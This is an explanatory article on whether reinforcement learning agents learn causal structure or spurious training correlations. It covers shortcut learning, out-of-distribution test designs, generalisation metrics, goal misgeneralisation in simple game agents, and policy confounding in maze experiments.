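# Whether reinforcement learning learns transferable structure or only correlations that hold in training

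## The question and its basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by rewarding it rather than by giving it the right answers. The system tries actions, receives a score for how well they turned out, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and as one stage in training large language models.

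A reinforcement learning system that scores perfectly in training may have learned how its environment works, so that it should still succeed when the environment changes. Or it may have learned cues that happened to accompany reward in training. The two look the same until the situations change. Researchers have studied which of them reinforcement learning produces, and when, through mathematics, experiments on games, examination of the insides of trained networks, and comparison with animals and people. They disagree, partly because "it learned the structure" can mean several different things.

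### Agents, rewards and policies

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes the loop that nearly all of this work shares. An *agent* receives an *observation* from its environment, such as the current screen of a video game, and chooses an *action*, such as a joystick move. The environment changes in response and sends back a new observation and a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a single game.

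Observations are often incomplete. An agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and doors in several places may look the same but require different moves.

What training tries to raise is the *return*, the total reward from some point onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry. *Regret* is how far an agent's return falls short of the best achievable. If two policies earn the same return, the reward does not favour either, whatever each relies on. The training method may still be biased towards one, often the simpler.

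*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes methods by whose experience they learn from. *On-policy* methods use only data that the agent's current policy generates. *Off-policy* methods also use data from other policies, such as those of an earlier version of the agent or a human expert. *Offline* methods gather no new data and learn from a fixed set of records.

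A learner's *training distribution* is the set of situations it meets in training and how often it meets each one. An on-policy agent's own behaviour partly determines this distribution. Once it has found a good route through a maze, it mostly sees that route and rarely sees the rest. A policy's *visited states* are the situations it enters while following its rewarded behaviour (some discussions call them a "reward corridor"). A situation is *out of distribution*, or OOD, if it differs from the training distribution in some stated respect. The difference may lie within one environment, as when the maze agent is placed in a part of the maze it never uses, or between environments, as when a game generates a new level for every episode. An agent can handle one kind of difference well and the other badly.

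### Seeing and doing

Smoke is good evidence of fire, but making smoke does not start a fire. Pearl and Mackenzie use this example in *The Book of Why* to show the difference between what a person can predict from seeing something and what they can predict from causing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation for this difference. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) writes P(y | x) for the probability of y given that we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y given that we set x ourselves, regardless of what would normally determine it.

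Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference between observing and intervening with sailors and scurvy. P(healthy | fruit) is the probability that a sailor who happened to eat fruit is healthy, while P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability that a sailor is healthy if everyone on the ship has to eat it. If officers got most of the fruit and also the better quarters, the first probability would overstate the benefit of fruit.

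A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and reward that holds in training but would break if someone set the cue independently. *Causal structure* consists of the facts about what changes when something is set from outside. For a reward-trained agent, the relevant comparison is between P(reward | cue), the probability of reward when the cue is observed, and P(reward | do(cue)), the probability of reward when the cue is set from outside. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and comes to treat a blue sky as a sign that it is safe to accelerate. Changing the sky's color would not make the road safer, and the rule is useless in overcast Seattle.

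Such facts tend to carry over because they come in separable pieces. In the scurvy case, fruit supplies vitamin C and vitamin C prevents the disease, so the whole distribution factors as

P(fruit) × P(vitamin C | fruit) × P(scurvy | vitamin C)

When a ship takes on more fruit, only the first term changes. The vitamin content of a lemon and the body's need for the vitamin stay the same. A learner that had split the same statistics into terms in a non-causal order, starting with how common the disease is, would have to re-estimate every term.

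Pearl argued that passive observation alone cannot yield facts about interventions, and he concluded that the learning systems of 2018 were limited to association. His argument applies less strongly to reinforcement learning than to systems that only fit recorded data, because a reinforcement learning agent takes actions. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) makes the same distinction between watching another agent act, which gives associations, and asking about the results of one's own actions, which concerns interventions.

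Learning from someone else's records can therefore go wrong in a way that learning from one's own actions avoids. Suppose, as da Costa Cunha and colleagues do, that doctors give an aggressive treatment mainly to patients they sense are gravely ill. Write s for what the records show about a patient, a for the treatment, u for the hidden severity and R for the outcome. Then

seeing: E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

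doing: E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The two lines differ only in the last term. In the records, severe cases are more common in the treated group, so the treatment can look harmful even when it helps. The two lines would agree if nothing hidden had influenced the doctors' choices, so the problem comes from that hidden influence rather than from off-policy data itself.

Deng and colleagues warn that an on-policy agent can still learn spurious correlations, because it intervenes on its actions but not on the rest of what it observes. A recommendation system may learn by trial that showing certain items gets clicks, yet be unable to tell whether the clicks were caused by the topic or by the clickbait wording that came with every such item. The agent's behaviour can even create such correlations by limiting what it sees, an effect known as policy confounding.

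### A lamp and two levers

In a hypothetical example, an agent enters a room with two levers and can pull only one. One lever gives a point and the other gives nothing. The room has a lamp, and a visible cable connects the rewarded lever to the coin box. The left lever is the rewarded one in half of the 100 training rooms, and the lamp is on in those rooms and off in the others.

One policy pulls the left lever if the lamp is on and the right lever if it is off. Another traces the cable and pulls whichever lever it reaches. Both earn 100. Neither further training nor exploration in these rooms can show which rule is sound, because both rules predict the same result for every pull, even of the wrong lever. To find out, the agent would need to turn the lamp on or off, which it cannot do.

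In 100 new rooms, a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on. In the training rooms, the probability that the left lever gives the reward given that the lamp is on was 1. Given do(lamp on), it is 1/2, because switching on the lamp does not affect the cable. The wiring policy still scores 100. The lamp policy scores about 50, with about a 96% chance of scoring between 40 and 60.

A third policy also earns 100 in training if the rooms always come in the same order. The agent can memorise the sequence left, right, right, left and so on. This policy uses neither the lamp nor the cable, so it fails in any new set of rooms, even one where the lamp is still reliable and the lamp policy would succeed.

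| Policy | Training rooms | New rooms, lamp still reliable | New rooms, lamp random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the memorised list | 100 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Follow the lamp | 100 | 100 | about 50 |
| Follow the wiring | 100 | 100 | 100 |

da Costa Cunha and colleagues ran a close relative of this experiment on CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can score at most 500. They gave one agent the four physical readings it needed plus eight extra numbers that gave away the best action during training. At test time they replaced the eight numbers with noise. The agent's average score fell from 416 to 15. A second agent, which never saw the extra numbers, scored 500 both times.

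With a heavier pole, the agent with the extra numbers did better in training, 490 against 346, but then fell to 14. Anyone choosing between the two agents by training reward would have picked the wrong one. The experiment supports only narrow conclusions. The experimenters decided which readings to hide, so we can't conclude much from the second agent's success about whether an agent could learn on its own which readings to trust. An agent is also more likely to rely on a cue that gives the answer directly than on most cues it will meet.

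### Memorised sequences, shortcuts and structure

The table's rows list three things a learner may acquire. A memorised sequence is specific to particular training episodes. A *shortcut* is a behaviour that relies on a spurious correlation and works wherever that correlation holds. Structure is what still works when the correlation no longer holds.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes nearly the same distinctions for neural networks in general. Some decision rules fit the training examples but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcuts work on new examples of the same kind but fail on examples that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended solution works on both.

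In their demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer.

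Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right rule, so which rule the learner picks up depends partly on how it is built. Geirhos and colleagues used a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location shortcut. The learner's design may also matter in the lamp example, because a bright spot on the wall is easier to pick out of an image than the path of a cable.

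Whether "follow the lamp" counts as a shortcut depends on which changes we have in mind, and the three-way split hides this. Suppose that the electrician who fitted the rooms ran the lamp off the left lever's circuit. The lamp still causes no payout, but it is on because the left lever is live, so following it will work in every building wired that way. An agent that knew this would know something true about how the rooms work, including that it should go back to the cable if the bulb blows. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. A claim that an agent has learned structure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the changes under which the agent should still succeed.

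### The parts of structure

Structure has three parts, and an agent can have some without the others. The first is the *dynamics*, meaning how the environment responds to actions. For example, a live lever releases a coin, and a wall stops movement. Information inside an agent that lets it predict the consequences of its actions is often called a *world model*. The second part is *reusable skill*, such as tracing a cable or finding a way round obstacles. The third is the *goal*, which is what the agent's behaviour is organised to bring about. An engineer may understand how a bicycle stays upright but be unable to ride one, and learning to ride would not ensure that the engineer chose the right destination.

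Deng and colleagues distinguish between changes in background colour, in physical properties such as an object's mass, in the target's position, and in how the environment gives rewards. An agent's success under one kind of change is weak evidence that it will succeed under another. For example, a robot arm that still works when the wallpaper changes may drop a heavier cup.

Recent experiments by Brown and Young (2026) clearly show the separation of skill from goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that changed every episode. Most of the agents were then trained on a second object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes containing two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They ran 276 pairings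 for 100 episodes each.

The training reward did not specify which of two objects to pursue, but the agents' choices still followed a fairly consistent ranking. A single score for each object predicted which of a pair an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairings. The rankings reflected each agent's training history. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and agents remained attracted to features of the first goal object after training on the second. An agent that had lost its ability to navigate a maze could hardly have produced such a ranking. The mazes are tiny and the agents simple, so these particular preferences may not carry over to other settings, but the experiment establishes that navigation can transfer even when training leaves the destination undetermined. An agent that competently pursues something other than what its designers rewarded is usually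 said to show *goal misgeneralisation*.

### Why the matter is disputed

An agent can earn high training reward by following a memorised list, using a shortcut or grasping structure, so reward alone can't show which it has done. Geirhos and colleagues propose that we should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance well enough, a rule they adapt from one the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for the study of animals. The rule is a sensible burden of proof, but it doesn't establish what most trained agents have learned, since a shortcut that could explain a score need not be what produced it.

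Failure in a changed environment is also hard to interpret, because an agent can fail there even if it has learned something that transfers. Image classifiers will confidently label an abstract pattern "guitar" when it shares a few curves with one, and Geirhos and colleagues take this as generalisation in an unintended direction rather than a lack of generalisation. Agents can do the same on a larger scale. Suppose an agent has learned to trace cables, work levers and find its way between rooms, all in order to reach lit lamps. In an environment where reaching lit lamps no longer brings reward, it will earn very little, even though it uses a good deal of accurate and transferable knowledge to reach them.

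## How tests outside the training distribution work

To find out what an agent has learned, researchers train it, change something about its task, and test it without further training. Standard benchmarks mostly leave out this change. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who use the popular Atari games usually test an agent on exactly the same game it trained on.

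In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that every paper proposing a new reinforcement learning algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, explicitly or not. Hardly anyone needs a program that plays Atari, so readers care about the scores because they hope the same method will work on a later problem, which Vinitsky calls the "hidden challenge problem". He thinks the scores are very weak evidence that it will, since nobody has specified the later problem or how the games resemble it.

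His complaint is about algorithms, not trained agents. An algorithm might successfully train a separate agent for each of a hundred games, even if every one of those agents would fail when its game changed slightly.

### What the experimenter changes

Kirk and colleagues describe each version of an environment by its *context*. These are the settings that stay fixed within an episode but can differ between episodes, such as floor friction or the random number used to generate a level. The experimenter trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests it on another. Six designs are common, and the lever rooms can illustrate all of them.

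| Test | Example in the lever rooms | What success counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels of the same kind | New rooms, with the lamp still reliable | Reciting a memorised list |
| Changed appearance | Walls in a new colour | Relying on the old colour |
| Changed dynamics | Levers that need a push instead of a pull | Repeating a fixed movement |
| Cue set against the goal | A lamp that now lights only when the right lever is live | Following the lamp |
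| Simplified task | The dead lever is gone | Choosing a side without looking for a lever |
| New combination of known parts | A locked door and a lever in one room, after training on each separately | Coping with each part only in its usual setting |

Procgen is a well-known test on unseen levels. It is a set of arcade games whose levels are generated by a program from random seeds. An agent usually trains on 200 levels and then plays levels drawn from the whole range. An agent that succeeds on these can't be relying on memorised routes, but it may still be using a shortcut, as in the new lever rooms where the lamp was still reliable. Kirk and colleagues add that seeds give the experimenter little control, since an experimenter can't request the same level with a slippery floor. They recommend environments that generate some features at random and let the researcher set others.

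An agent that fails after its environment changes in appearance may have used the old colours to decide what to do, or it may no longer recognise the objects it needs.

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tests agents under changed dynamics while keeping nearly everything else the same. The agent must turn a row of 32 black or white cells all white. At each step it flips one cell, and then a hidden rule recolours every cell according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The agent can learn the rule only by observing the results of its flips. Pan trained agents on one set of rules and tested them on others. A standard DQN agent reached the goal in 7.3 percent of episodes under the training rules and 4.8 percent under the new ones.

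Making a cue conflict with the goal gives a clearer result than making the cue random. If the lamp is random, an agent that follows it scores about 50 out of 100, the same as one that guesses. If the lamp is reversed, the follower scores 0 while the guesser still scores about 50. The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used CoinRun, a running-and-jumping game in which only the coin brings reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and the experimenters then moved it, a change that can separate an agent's skill from its goal. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so they also measured how often an agent would pass through the same spot if the coin were invisible.

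To test new combinations, researchers must control at least two features. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, some training environments vary friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others vary gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. An environment with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values. One with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 requires *extrapolation*, because the agent has seen neither value. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly, so failure there is weaker evidence about an agent than failure on a new combination. Researchers can also test robots on unfamiliar sequences of familiar actions using ToyBlocks, a simulated robot workbench from the Allen Institute for AI, according to O'Shei (2026), in *ToyBlocks brings controlled baselines to robot learning*.

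Researchers have used some of these designs more than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state, which includes the layout of a level, and 29 varied what the agent sees. Only 19 varied the dynamics, and just one varied the dynamics alone. Layouts and colours are easier to change than the physics of a simulator.

### Out of which distribution?

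The phrase "robust out of distribution" means little unless the writer specifies what changed between training and testing. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, using published results from simulated robot-hand tasks. They compared several methods for training robots from images, including PIE-G and SGQN. Their training figures are approximate because they read them off graphs.

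| Success rate (percent) | PIE-G | SGQN |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 86 | 89 |
| Large changes of colour | 60 | 32 |
| Large changes of camera view | 16 | 51 |

PIE-G copes much better with new colours and SGQN with a new camera view. Neither is simply the more robust.

Papers can classify the same change differently, so a label alone can mislead. Wibowo and colleagues divide an environment into five parts that can change: the starting state, the observations, the dynamics, the reward, and the machinery that carries out the policy. They treat a table's colour as part of the starting state if it stays fixed for the whole episode, whereas Kirk and colleagues put changes of colour under observation. It is clearer to say that the table changed colour than to use either label.

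The experimenter must also check that nothing else changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes failing to check this as the most common mistake. If the new paint in the lever rooms covers the cable as well as the walls, even an agent that understands the wiring will have to guess.

### Measuring the drop

The simplest measure is the *generalisation gap*. If R is the policy's average return,

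gap = R(training contexts) − R(test contexts)

Kirk and colleagues warn that a small gap between training and test scores can simply mean that a policy is bad everywhere. Suppose an agent trained on a game scores 90 on it and 30 on a variant, a gap of 60 points. If pressing buttons at random earns 10 on the original game and 20 on the variant, random play has a gap of −10, so by this measure it generalises better than the trained agent. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by their test scores and using the gap as a supplement.

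Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, subtract the score of random play from each result first. Write A for the agent's average score and B for that of random play. Then

change = [(A_variant − B_variant) − (A_original − B_original)] / |A_original − B_original|

In the example, this is

[(30 − 20) − (90 − 10)] / |90 − 10| = (10 − 80) / 80 = −87.5%

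The agent beat random play by 80 points in the training environment but by only 10 on the variant, so it lost seven-eighths of its advantage. Its raw score fell by 67 percent, which understates the loss because random play would earn 20 of the agent's 30 points on the variant.

This correction accounts for the score of random play but not for the best possible score. If the best possible score on the variant is 40, no agent can beat random play by more than 20 points, and this agent has achieved half of that. The corrected change would still be −87.5 percent if the best possible score were 400.

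Pan handles this problem by comparing agents with a planning program that knows the true rule and can look a limited distance ahead. That program reached the goal in only 18.7 percent of episodes. The agent's 4.8 percent on new rules is about a quarter of the planner's rate, which is poor, but much better than it would be if the planner had succeeded in every episode.

Chance also makes results harder to compare, because agents trained in the same way from different random starting points can score quite differently. Vinitsky, drawing on earlier statistical work, notes that even 50 repeat runs may be too few to show that two algorithms differ.

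### Why failure on an easier task is more revealing

A poor test score may mean that the test was harder. In Pan's experiment, 22 of the 30 held-out rules were chaotic, which means they produce irregular patterns. Pan had not set out to make the test difficult, but the procedure for choosing rules picked ones that were as different as possible, and most of those were chaotic. Some of the drop from 7.3 to 4.8 percent may therefore reflect harder rules rather than habits that worked only under the training rules.

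Blüml and colleagues avoid this problem by making the task easier. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. HackAtari, their collection of altered Atari games, includes a version in which the cars have stopped. An agent that had learned to cross by avoiding cars should have no trouble with it.

A small calculation shows what the easier test gains. Compare two hypotheses: S, that the agent relies on a shortcut, and I, that it has learned the intended rule. Let F be failure on the variant. By Bayes' rule,

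P(S | F) / P(I | F) = [P(S) / P(I)] × [P(F | S) / P(F | I)]

The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly the failure favours S. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The other probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Variant | P(F given S) | P(F given I) | Likelihood ratio | P(S given F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Easier | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |

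An agent that learned the intended rule would often fail the harder variant too, so failure there is little evidence that an agent learned the shortcut. Failure on the easier variant is stronger evidence because an agent with the intended rule would rarely fail it. This holds even though an agent with the shortcut is slightly less likely to fail the easier variant than the harder one.

Making the task easier helps much less in interpreting successes than in interpreting failures. On the same figures, passing the harder test favours the intended rule by 0.40 to 0.10, a ratio of 4, and passing the easier test favours it by 0.95 to 0.20, a ratio of 4.75.

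The result depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that an agent with the intended rule fails, and that figure assumes the variant is easier for the agent. Blüml and colleagues had people play their variants, and counted a variant as a simplification if people did at least as well as before. But people already know about roads and stationary cars. A network trained only on moving traffic may misread a screen of stationary cars even if its rule for crossing is sound. If that raises this chance of failure to 0.40, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 2, and the probability of a shortcut falls from 94 to 67 percent. Blüml and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no common scale of difficulty across their variants, which makes the size of a performance drop hard to interpret.

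A failure on a simplified task is therefore good evidence that the agent depended on something the change removed, but weaker evidence about what that was. To identify it, the experimenter needs to test further variants that each change one feature.

### When training leaves the rule open

A more basic objection is that the agent may not have made a mistake. *CoinRun* (2023) points out that "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent reward functions on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. When an agent trained on those levels is tested with the coin elsewhere, it has to follow one or the other, and nothing in its training favours either.

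*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the problem in general form. Suppose a rule r agrees with the intended rule f* on every training input but has a shorter description. No training observation can distinguish the two, so a learner biased toward short descriptions may learn r. In one example, the intended task is to decide whether two points in a network lie on the same loop, exactly half the loop apart. In the training examples, the answer always matches the answer to a simpler question, whether the points are connected at all. This problem is usually called *underspecification*, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020).

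The objection is correct that the agent's choice was not an error by the standard of its training. But the test is still a way to find out which rule the agent learned, and anyone who plans to use the agent needs to know that.

Some tests are unfair in a stronger sense, because no policy could do well in both training and the test. This would happen if the red lever gave the reward in training and the blue lever gave it in the test, with nothing to mark the difference. Failure would then not be evidence about the agent. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a single policy should be optimal across all the training and test tasks. CoinRun with a moved coin meets this condition, because going to the coin is best in both settings. The agent could have learned a policy that works in both, even though nothing in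 its training favored that policy.

More varied training data can determine whether a model learns transferable structure or only correlations that hold in training. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of prediction tasks (not reinforcement learning) with realistic differences between training and test data, supplies several kinds of training data for each task. Earlier studies had found that models with similar scores in training could differ greatly once the data changed. On most WILDS tasks, scores from repeat runs varied only slightly more on changed data than on data like that used in training, with an average standard deviation of 2.6 compared with 2.0. The varied training data may be the reason, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

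### What a pass can hide

Varied training creates the opposite problem, because a test may no longer be new. Many experiments train an agent to find a goal in a dark room, then test it on goal positions left out of training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent may solve such a test by interpolating between nearby positions it has practised. In the paper's experiments, most training goals were near the centre of the room and the test goals were near the edges.

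Passing a test after varied training is still good evidence of generalisation if the test goes well beyond that variation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained on CoinRun levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent could later reach coins anywhere in the level. Most of those positions were well outside the training range, so interpolation cannot explain the result. The modest variation in training had made "go to the end" a worse policy than "go to the coin". The same test scores would have been much weaker evidence of generalisation if the coins had covered the whole level in training.

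A program can also pass a test because the researchers who developed it used what they knew about the test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) examined a benchmark in which programs answer questions about pictures and the common answers differ between training and test. Most published methods relied on knowledge of how the benchmark's designers had made that split. Some did well by answering mostly "yes" where the usual training answer was "no". Researchers had also used the test questions to choose between models. Both practices can help a program pass without it learning anything more about pictures.

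### Failing at first and learning fast

Most of these tests are *zero-shot*, meaning the agent gets no training in the test environment and no data from it beforehand. An agent with memory may still adjust within a single episode. Kirk and colleagues defend the restriction because a robot or a car has to perform reasonably well from its first use.

A zero-shot score can understate what an agent has learned. Suppose two agents in the lever rooms both follow the lamp. The first knows nothing else, while the second also learned to trace cables but uses the lamp because it is quicker. When the lamp becomes random, both get a zero-shot score of about 50. If training continues, the second agent may go back to the cable after a few unrewarded pulls, while the first has to learn about cables from the beginning.

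Wibowo and colleagues therefore measure the immediate drop separately from the recovery. In their experiments on a grid of squares, they change one part of the environment after 250 episodes, let the agent keep learning, and record how long it takes to recover and how much of its performance it regains. A quick recovery might only mean that the changed environment is easy to learn, so the experimenter also needs to train a fresh agent on that environment alone. If the experienced agent learns no faster than the fresh one, its earlier training did not help it learn the changed environment.

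## Theory: how rewarded behaviour creates its own correlations

In the lever rooms, the link between the lamp and the reward came from the way someone had arranged the rooms. An agent can also create such a link by its own behaviour. As it gets better at a task it settles on a route, and along that route some facts always occur together. The agent can then stop using one of them, even if it would need that fact anywhere else. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, named this effect *policy confounding*. (Systems that imitate a demonstrator can pick up false cues too, but there the demonstrator's behaviour creates the link.)

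Policy confounding harms *out-of-trajectory generalisation*, an agent's ability to cope with unfamiliar routes through a familiar environment. Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee along a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. It has often been in the printer room, but hardly ever on a coffee errand.

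### How a cue becomes redundant

The main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, where it sees a green or purple signal. A green goal and a purple goal are at the right-hand end. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. It can always see its own location, but it sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the signal.

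Early in training, the agent wanders and may reach the right-hand end by any route after either signal, so it has to remember the signal to choose the right goal. Later it finds the shortest routes and settles on two of them, say the upper row after green and the lower row after purple. From then on, its location reveals which signal it saw. The agent can forget the signal after its first move and still earn the highest possible return, as long as it stays on those two routes.

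Pearl's notation makes the dependence on the policy clear. An agent that keeps to its routes always gets +1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone placed the agent there, the reward would be +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

Suau and colleagues make this precise by asking how much information an agent has to keep. Let s be everything the agent has observed so far, and let Φ(s), its *state representation*, be the part it uses. The representation is *Markov* if the agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest, either in predicting reward or in predicting what it will represent next:

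R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

Both equations must hold for every state s and every action a, where s′ is the next state. A representation is *π-Markov* if the equations hold for the states that a policy π visits and the actions it takes there. A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any variable would make at least one equation fail.

In the maze, the minimal Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards. Proposition 1 in *Bad Habits* states more generally that, for any policy and any minimal Markov representation, there is a π-Markov representation that needs no extra variables in the states the policy visits, and for some policies it needs fewer. In the extreme case, an agent that never moves needs no information, because the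 same thing happens to it at every step. A companion theorem states that whenever the π-Markov representation needs fewer variables, the policy has confounded it, meaning that some prediction that is correct on the usual route would be wrong if someone set the represented variables from outside.

These results show that a smaller representation is good enough on the usual route, but not that a neural network will find it or will drop a variable it already uses.

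An agent can also replace a relevant variable with an irrelevant one. In a maze with no randomness, an agent that always takes the same route is always in the same place at step 10. It can therefore choose its moves by step number and ignore its surroundings, but this stops working if something delays it by a step.

### The experiment on ice

To find out whether networks drop the signal, Suau and colleagues trained agents in the T-Maze with PPO, a widely used on-policy method. During training, they periodically tested the agents in a version with ice in the middle, which makes an agent slide from one row to the other. After the slide, the agent is on a route it could have taken in the original maze. If it still remembers the signal, it can reach the correct goal.

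The score on ice, averaged over ten training runs, at first rose along with the ordinary score, then fell as the agents committed to their routes.

Suau and colleagues also tested directly whether the network used its memory of the signal. They gave the trained network the same record of recent observations twice, once with the signal's colour switched, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the switch had a strong effect in the top right-hand corner, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start, so the agents had learned to use the remembered signal when choosing a goal and then stopped using it.

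This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the agents couldn't handle ice. The results for DQN, an off-policy method, also rule it out, because agents trained with it did as well as possible both with and without the ice.

The problem also occurs in tasks that don't require memory. In another of their mazes, Diversion, the agent can always see both its row and its column. The best route stays in the top row, so an agent can learn to ignore the row. PPO agents did badly when a diversion sign forced them into the bottom row.

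### One location, two rewards

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) examines a corridor called Key2Door, with locations numbered 0 to 6. A key is at the left end and a door is at the right end. The agent can see its location and whether it has the key. It gets +1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without, and loses 0.01 at each step. In training it always starts at location 2, so it should go left for the key and then right to the door.

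An agent that does this passes location 6 only when it has the key. Leaving out the small step penalties, the expected reward for moving right from there is

seeing: E[R | location 6] = 1

doing: E[R | do(location 6)] = 1 × P(key) + 0 × P(no key) = P(key)

In the second line, P(key) depends on whoever places the agent there. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a key, the expected reward is 1/2. In Suau's test, the agent starts at location 6 without a key, so it gets nothing for moving right. It should go back along the corridor to fetch the key, but an agent that relies on location alone goes straight to the door.

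Everything in this test could also happen in the training corridor. An agent could walk right from location 2, ignore the key and reach location 6 without it, but a competent agent stops doing this.

The correlation also gets stronger as the agent improves. Suau calculated how often agents of different quality would have the key when they reached location 6. The last two columns of the table concern the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the average for that location.

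| Probability of taking the best action | Probability of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83 percent of the time, because it starts so close to the key. At 0.9, the agent could learn from only about one visit in a thousand that the key matters at location 6.

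### How the training method can help

Suau argues that a standard piece of reinforcement learning machinery partly counteracts this. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the network by an amount that depends on how good each sampled action was. One way to measure this is Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The average adjustment is then

E[∇ log π(a | s) × Q(s, a)]

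where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the network's parameters that would make action a more likely. In practice, most methods replace Q with the advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Here V(Φ(s)) is the average value, under the current policy, of all the states that share the representation Φ(s). If Φ keeps only location, then V at location 6 averages over visits with and without the key.

The theorem in *Breaking Habits* is that

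A = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃)

P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a, given that its representation is Φ(s). Q̃ is the average Q-value of all the other state-action pairs that share this representation, weighted by how often they occur. V is the average over all the pairs, so V = P × Q + (1 − P) × Q̃, and subtracting this from Q gives the result.

The factor 1 − P shrinks the adjustment for what the agent does most often and barely changes it for rare events. When the agent moves at random, the probability of having the key at location 6 and moving right is 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416. The other three combinations have an average Q-value of 0.477. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305, which matches the table.

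Subtracting V can matter even though it leaves the exact gradient unchanged. The probabilities of the actions in any state always add up to 1, so making every action more likely by the same amount has no effect, and any term that doesn't depend on the action cancels out. But this cancellation holds only in the average over all possible samples, and a real training batch contains a limited number of them.

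Suau's figures show that a batch can distort the update much more with Q-values than with advantages. An agent at location 6 with the key moves right with probability 0.9, and the Q-values are 1 for moving right and 0.950 for moving left. If a single number in the network controls the preference for moving right, the exact push on that number is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.950) = 0.0045, whether we use Q-values or advantages. If the agent visits location 6 ten times, it will move right every time in about 35 percent of cases. The average push is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 with Q-values, about 22 times too strong. With advantages it is 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.0006, which is too weak but much closer to the exact value.

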